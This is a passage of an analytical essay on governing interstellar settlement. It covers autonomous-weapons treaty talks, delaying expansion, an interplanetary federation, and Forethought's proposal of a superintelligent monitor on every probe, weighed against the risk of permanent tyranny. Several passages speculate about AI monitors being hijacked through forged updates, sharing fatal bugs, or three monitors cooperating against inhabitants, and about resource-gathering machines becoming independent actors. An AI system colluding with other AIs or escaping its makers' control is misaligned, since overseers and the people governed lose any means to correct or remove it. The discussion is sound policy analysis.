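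The UN talks on autonomous weapons address the premise about automation. The draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), written by a group of government experts, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which is close to full automation. A rule that people must control every attack would rule out most interstellar weapons, since nobody can supervise a projectile when each signal takes years to reach it. It could also hamper automatic defences that have only minutes to respond.

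Diplomats are focusing mainly on nearer-term weapons such as drones, and progress is slow. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, countries extended the talks by two years to "elaborate" a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

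The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts can still recommend a binding treaty when they report on the instrument's legal status. Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a treaty, because a software update can remove the human operator from a weapon without changing how it looks. A treaty between governments would also do little about the small groups that automation might arm.

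### Waiting before anyone leaves

Delaying expansion into space would keep the number of independent actors small while people learned which weapons are possible. Torres would put off space settlement for as long as possible. Deudney prefers selective restraint, mainly on large colonies, and told Crawford that he meant it to last for "at least the next several centuries", not for ever. Stone would delay only interstellar missions.

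Humanity would lose very little territory by pausing expansion beyond the Solar System. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by roughly one light year per year. A pause of 10,000 years would put only about two millionths of the reachable volume out of reach. The risk of extinction during the pause is a much larger drawback. If people confined to the Solar System had a one in 1,000 chance of extinction per century, they would have almost a 10 per cent chance of dying out in that time.

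Crawford worries that a long wait could also miss a brief opportunity to gain a foothold in the Solar System, which humanity may eventually need to survive. Stone is less concerned, because hardly any disaster would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. Stone favours making Earth safer before exporting what *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* calls "our fragile and unsustainable society".

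There are precedents for restraint. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone's sequel to that essay, points out that people once expected to mine Antarctica and fight over it, but instead left it mostly to scientists and wildlife. Antarctica is a weak test, though, because mining it would be difficult and expensive, and a country that broke the agreement could not start an unstoppable expansion.

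A single interstellar launch could defeat the policy. In 2025 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave 2248 as their median date for the first crewed interstellar mission, with a one in four chance that it would come by 2116. Robotic probes could leave sooner. Stone accepts that somebody may have to actively prevent interstellar missions. That would require authority over every launch site in the Solar System, which no government has.

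### A federation of worlds

Crawford would create that authority in stages. Governments would first strengthen the UN's existing space bodies. They might then give responsibility for space to the Trusteeship Council, a principal UN organ that no longer has any work. They could also found a world space agency, which the British rocket engineer Val Cleaver proposed in 1948. Eventually a federal world government would grow into an interplanetary one. Each colony would belong to it from its founding and run its own affairs, while the federation dealt with common problems such as war.

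Distance would not prevent a federal government from spanning the Solar System. Even a message to Pluto takes only about five hours, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when the United States wrote its constitution. The country has since added 37 states to the original 13. Crawford notes that no state has become totalitarian, and credits the federal constitution, which guarantees each state a republican government.

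That record is less reassuring than he suggests. Many states allowed slavery until the Civil War, and for much of the following century Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, so membership of a federation did not guarantee people's rights. Crawford cites the argument that the union prevented many other wars between the states. Having one war instead of many was a great improvement when the weapons were those of the nineteenth century, but a single war with planet-destroying weapons could destroy the federation and kill everybody in it.

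World government would also be politically difficult, because states would have to give up part of their sovereignty. Crawford admits that humanity lacks the sense of common identity this would require, though he hopes that seeing Earth from space will help to create one. He expects world government and space settlement to develop over a similar period, roughly the next century. If settlement came first, the colonies might refuse to join.

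A federation of this kind could not police other stars, because police sent from the Solar System would arrive decades too late.

### Stone's six conditions

The police would therefore have to live in each system already. In 2025 Stone set out six conditions that a government of the galaxy would have to meet:

1. It spreads ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
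3. It knows every route to a galactic risk or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can identify new alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of their government.

Stone says that such knowledge, observation and power basically describe God, and concludes that a superintelligent AI may have to exist before the first settlers leave. Astronomical suffering is on the list partly because someone might destroy a galaxy to end such suffering.

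No real system could meet these conditions if they are taken literally, but a less absolute standard can be estimated from the number of settlements. If 100 million settled systems each have a one in a billion chance per century of trying to start a galactic disaster, there will be about 1,000 attempts in a million years. To keep the chance of disaster at about 1 per cent, the government could miss only one attempt in 100,000. If attempts were a thousand times as common, it could miss only one in 100 million.

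### A monitor on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how such a government might work. Every probe leaving the Solar System would have to carry a superintelligent AI to guard the colony that the probe founded. The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property, defends its citizens and does nothing else. A supplement to the *AI 2040* scenario had briefly mentioned the idea before.

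The monitor would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its star system combined, so it would watch for new industry that might outgrow it and new superintelligent AIs that might oppose it. It would probably need to observe every large industrial facility and check how people used their computers. It would look for attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft to other stars, or disable the monitor.

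The monitor would stop people from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It would also block any departing probe that did not carry a copy of the monitor or that broke rules against wasteful racing. The inhabitants would govern themselves in everything else.

Forethought adds two optional duties for monitors. They could enforce contracts between distant systems, which would otherwise be hard to trust. If somebody in Andromeda cheated on a bargain with Earth, people on Earth would not find out for more than two million years. Monitors might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

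The monitors must travel with the first probes because punishing offenders afterwards would not work. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish it. A new colony consists of little more than the probe that founded it, so a monitor on board would control nearly everything from the start. A monitor that arrived after centuries of growth might have to fight a colony with established industry. A single unmonitored colony could also send out more unmonitored probes.

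Forethought leaves open who would write the rules. It says "legitimate authorities" should be able to change them, for example after a vote of everyone, and that every monitor should be told of any newly discovered way to destroy the universe. But that warning would take 50,000 years to reach a colony 50,000 light years away, and the colony's own scientists might make the same discovery in the meantime. Forethought suggests postponing expansion until technology is close to its limits, when few such discoveries should remain.

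Updates also create a weakness, because anyone who could forge one would control every monitor that accepted it. Making the rules hard to change would reduce this danger, but it would make mistakes in the first version harder to correct.

Identical monitors would share any bug. Using several designs would limit the damage but raise the chance that at least one design was faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every system uses the same one, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are unprotected. If ten designs each guard a tenth of 100 million systems, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least ten million systems are unprotected. A single design is therefore safer against a weapon that any one system could use to destroy the galaxy.

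### Other ways to limit independent actors

In the *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone argues that galactic disasters become inevitable when actors are numerous, have different values, and are powerful enough to cause one. Removing any of these three would greatly reduce the danger. The table lists the main strategies.

| Strategy | Feature it removes | Main cost | How it could fail |
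|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what each civilisation may own and give an enforcer much more | Power | The enforcer polices borders and communications | The enforcer becomes corrupt or causes a disaster itself |
| Limit ownership by agreement, with neighbours acting together against offenders | Power | Everyone must be ready to fight offenders | A few civilisations pool their resources |
| Build an alarm system into every civilisation's infrastructure | Power | Some surveillance everywhere | Nobody strong enough is near when the alarm sounds |
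| Found fewer independent colonies | Abundance | Many stars have no self-governing inhabitants | Too few survive local disasters, or too many to monitor |
| Give every system the same AI or the same values | Divergence | Less variety | Every system makes the same mistake |
| Send machines to gather resources while people stay at home | Abundance | Few people live among the stars | The machines become independent actors |
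| Let people live in virtual worlds that machines maintain | Power and abundance | They cannot affect the outside world | Digital minds turn out not to be conscious |

Limits on ownership help only against weapons that need enormous resources. If triggering vacuum decay took the energy of 100 stars and nobody owned more than one, 100 owners would have to conspire. But one star emits as much energy in a century as 100 stars do in a year, so an owner who could store it might wait instead. A limit of one star would not prevent anyone from building self-replicating probes, which need far less energy to start.

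The best number of colonies is similarly hard to choose because it depends on which weapons are possible, how well defence works and how quickly values drift apart. Stone expects to revise the number as people learn more. Adding colonies later would be easy, but reducing the number would mean taking self-government away from people who already had it.

Stone considers converging values one of the best reasons to worry less. Advanced civilisations might discover the same moral truths, or use similar AI systems that reach the same conclusions. They would only have to agree not to risk everyone's destruction. But if just one in a million disagreed, there would still be 100 dissenters among 100 million civilisations. Convergence could also be dangerous, because civilisations with the same values might all conclude that a galaxy full of suffering would be better destroyed. Stone notes that if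 every system ran the same program, the chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one.

Limited expansion would also require control over the machines involved. Machines sent to gather energy from distant stars would have to make decisions without waiting years for instructions, so their makers would have to guarantee their behaviour about as reliably as Forethought wants to guarantee that of its monitors. However, the task would be simpler, because there would be no inhabitants whose freedom the machines had to respect.

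A more drastic option is to accelerate whole star systems until the expansion of the universe separates them for ever. Stone thinks this could work on a small scale but would use up much of what the settlers were trying to protect. All these strategies also assume that there are no aliens. If there are, a cautious humanity could not keep the number of actors low, and might have more influence if it expanded quickly. Stone does not favour any one strategy and expects that a superintelligent AI would eventually replace any plan made now.

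### The danger of permanent tyranny

A monitor strong enough to stop every attack could also stop every rebellion. If its makers gave it bad rules, or somebody took control of it, nobody could remove it, and copies would already be travelling to new stars. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides or foreign armies arrived. None of these would help against an AI that does not age, needs no soldiers and has a counterpart in every neighbouring system. Stone concedes that the system described in 2025 has "very authoritarian vibes".

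Monitors are worth having only if this danger is small enough compared with the risk they remove. Stone puts the chance that galactic risks are real and could destroy a civilisation that fills a galaxy at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". If the chance is 20 per cent, and an unmonitored galaxy would be certain to cause such a disaster if the risks are real, then the risk without monitors is also 20 per cent. Monitors that reduced it to 1 per cent would be worth installing only if the chance of permanent tyranny was below 19 per cent, counting tyranny as equally bad as extinction. If tyranny would be twice as bad, because it could keep enormous numbers of people suffering, the limit would fall to 9.5 per cent.

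Forethought mainly replies that the monitor's mandate could be very narrow. Surveillance for vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough, but tax enforcement would not, because a few people avoiding their taxes would do little harm. Forethought thinks it will probably become possible to build AI systems that provably do only what their rules allow. It calls this a crux and says it would probably oppose the proposal without such guarantees. It does not trust any present government with this kind of power.

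Such a guarantee would be a strong safeguard, but it could cover only what the rules specify. Inspectors can recognise the large machines covered by a ban on launching unmonitored probes, but to enforce a ban on astronomical suffering, the monitor would have to judge which beings can suffer and examine what happens inside computers and perhaps homes. A mandate that includes the ban on suffering is much harder to keep narrow, but leaving it out would give cruel rulers complete freedom within their own systems.

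Divided control offers a second safeguard. Crawford relies on the checks between levels of a federal government, each of which can resist the others. Deudney fears that armed colonies would frighten a world government into becoming a dictatorship. Crawford answers that colonies that belonged to the federation from the start would not threaten Earth. This works as long as the colonies stay in the federation, but they might try to secede, as eleven American states did.

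In an interstellar civilization, the checks would have to operate within each star system. Suppose every system had three monitors of different designs, and any two could overrule the third. If each monitor had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent. This arrangement would protect against both tyranny and missed attacks, and would be much safer than giving different systems different designs. But the flaws might not be independent. Designers who used similar methods could repeat one another's mistakes, and three superintelligent monitors might cooperate against the inhabitants.

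The *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion to separate surveillance from the use of force. A distributed surveillance system would delete everything irrelevant, alert others to anything dangerous, and have little power of its own, which would make it much harder to use for tyranny. However, it would protect a star system only if somebody nearby was able and willing to act, and the people nearest might be the ones building the weapon.

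The third proposal, which Stone supports, is a "long reflection", a period in which people think carefully about what they value before they begin an expansion they cannot reverse. An authority would have to prevent launches during that period, and it could abuse that power. But it would govern only one planetary system, and its subjects could replace it if they kept control of its machinery. A mistake would be less permanent than one copied to millions of stars.

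Forethought also suggests that monitors could switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable system and the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Most people might live after that date, so only a small share would live under surveillance. The first generations would still have to trust that the monitors would obey, and after the shutdown nobody would be left to prevent suffering.

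### If defence dominates

In 2025 Stone expected attack to beat defence at the limits of technology. By the sequel, Stone thought that fundamental physics favours defence, though by an uncertain margin. If that is right, the case for a powerful monitor is much weaker, because settlements could protect themselves from ordinary weapons by dispersing and moving, and would have less reason to strike first.

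The acceptable risk of tyranny would be much lower too. If defences alone reduced the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and adding monitors could reduce it only to 1 per cent, the monitors would be worth having only if their chance of causing permanent tyranny was below 1 per cent. Money and effort would be better spent on defences, such as outposts at empty stars, debris screens and habitats away from planets. Planets and closely spaced rivals would still need arms control, since defence is weakest in those cases.

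Forethought argues that three dangers would remain even if no system could conquer another. Settlers could waste resources in a race to claim territory. One reckless system could trigger vacuum decay, which no defence can stop. A cruel government could create astronomical suffering while its defences kept rescuers out. Monitors might still be justified to guard against these dangers, but they would not have to prevent ordinary wars between systems.

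If defence were easier than attack, the timing of any agreement would matter more. A colony that had left without a monitor could refuse one for ever, whereas if attack were easier, a central authority could at least threaten the colony, though so could many others. Strong defence would also give settlers more reason to hurry, because whoever reached a star first could keep it. An agreement on who may claim which stars would reduce that pressure, but the parties would have to make it while they could still stop one another from leaving.
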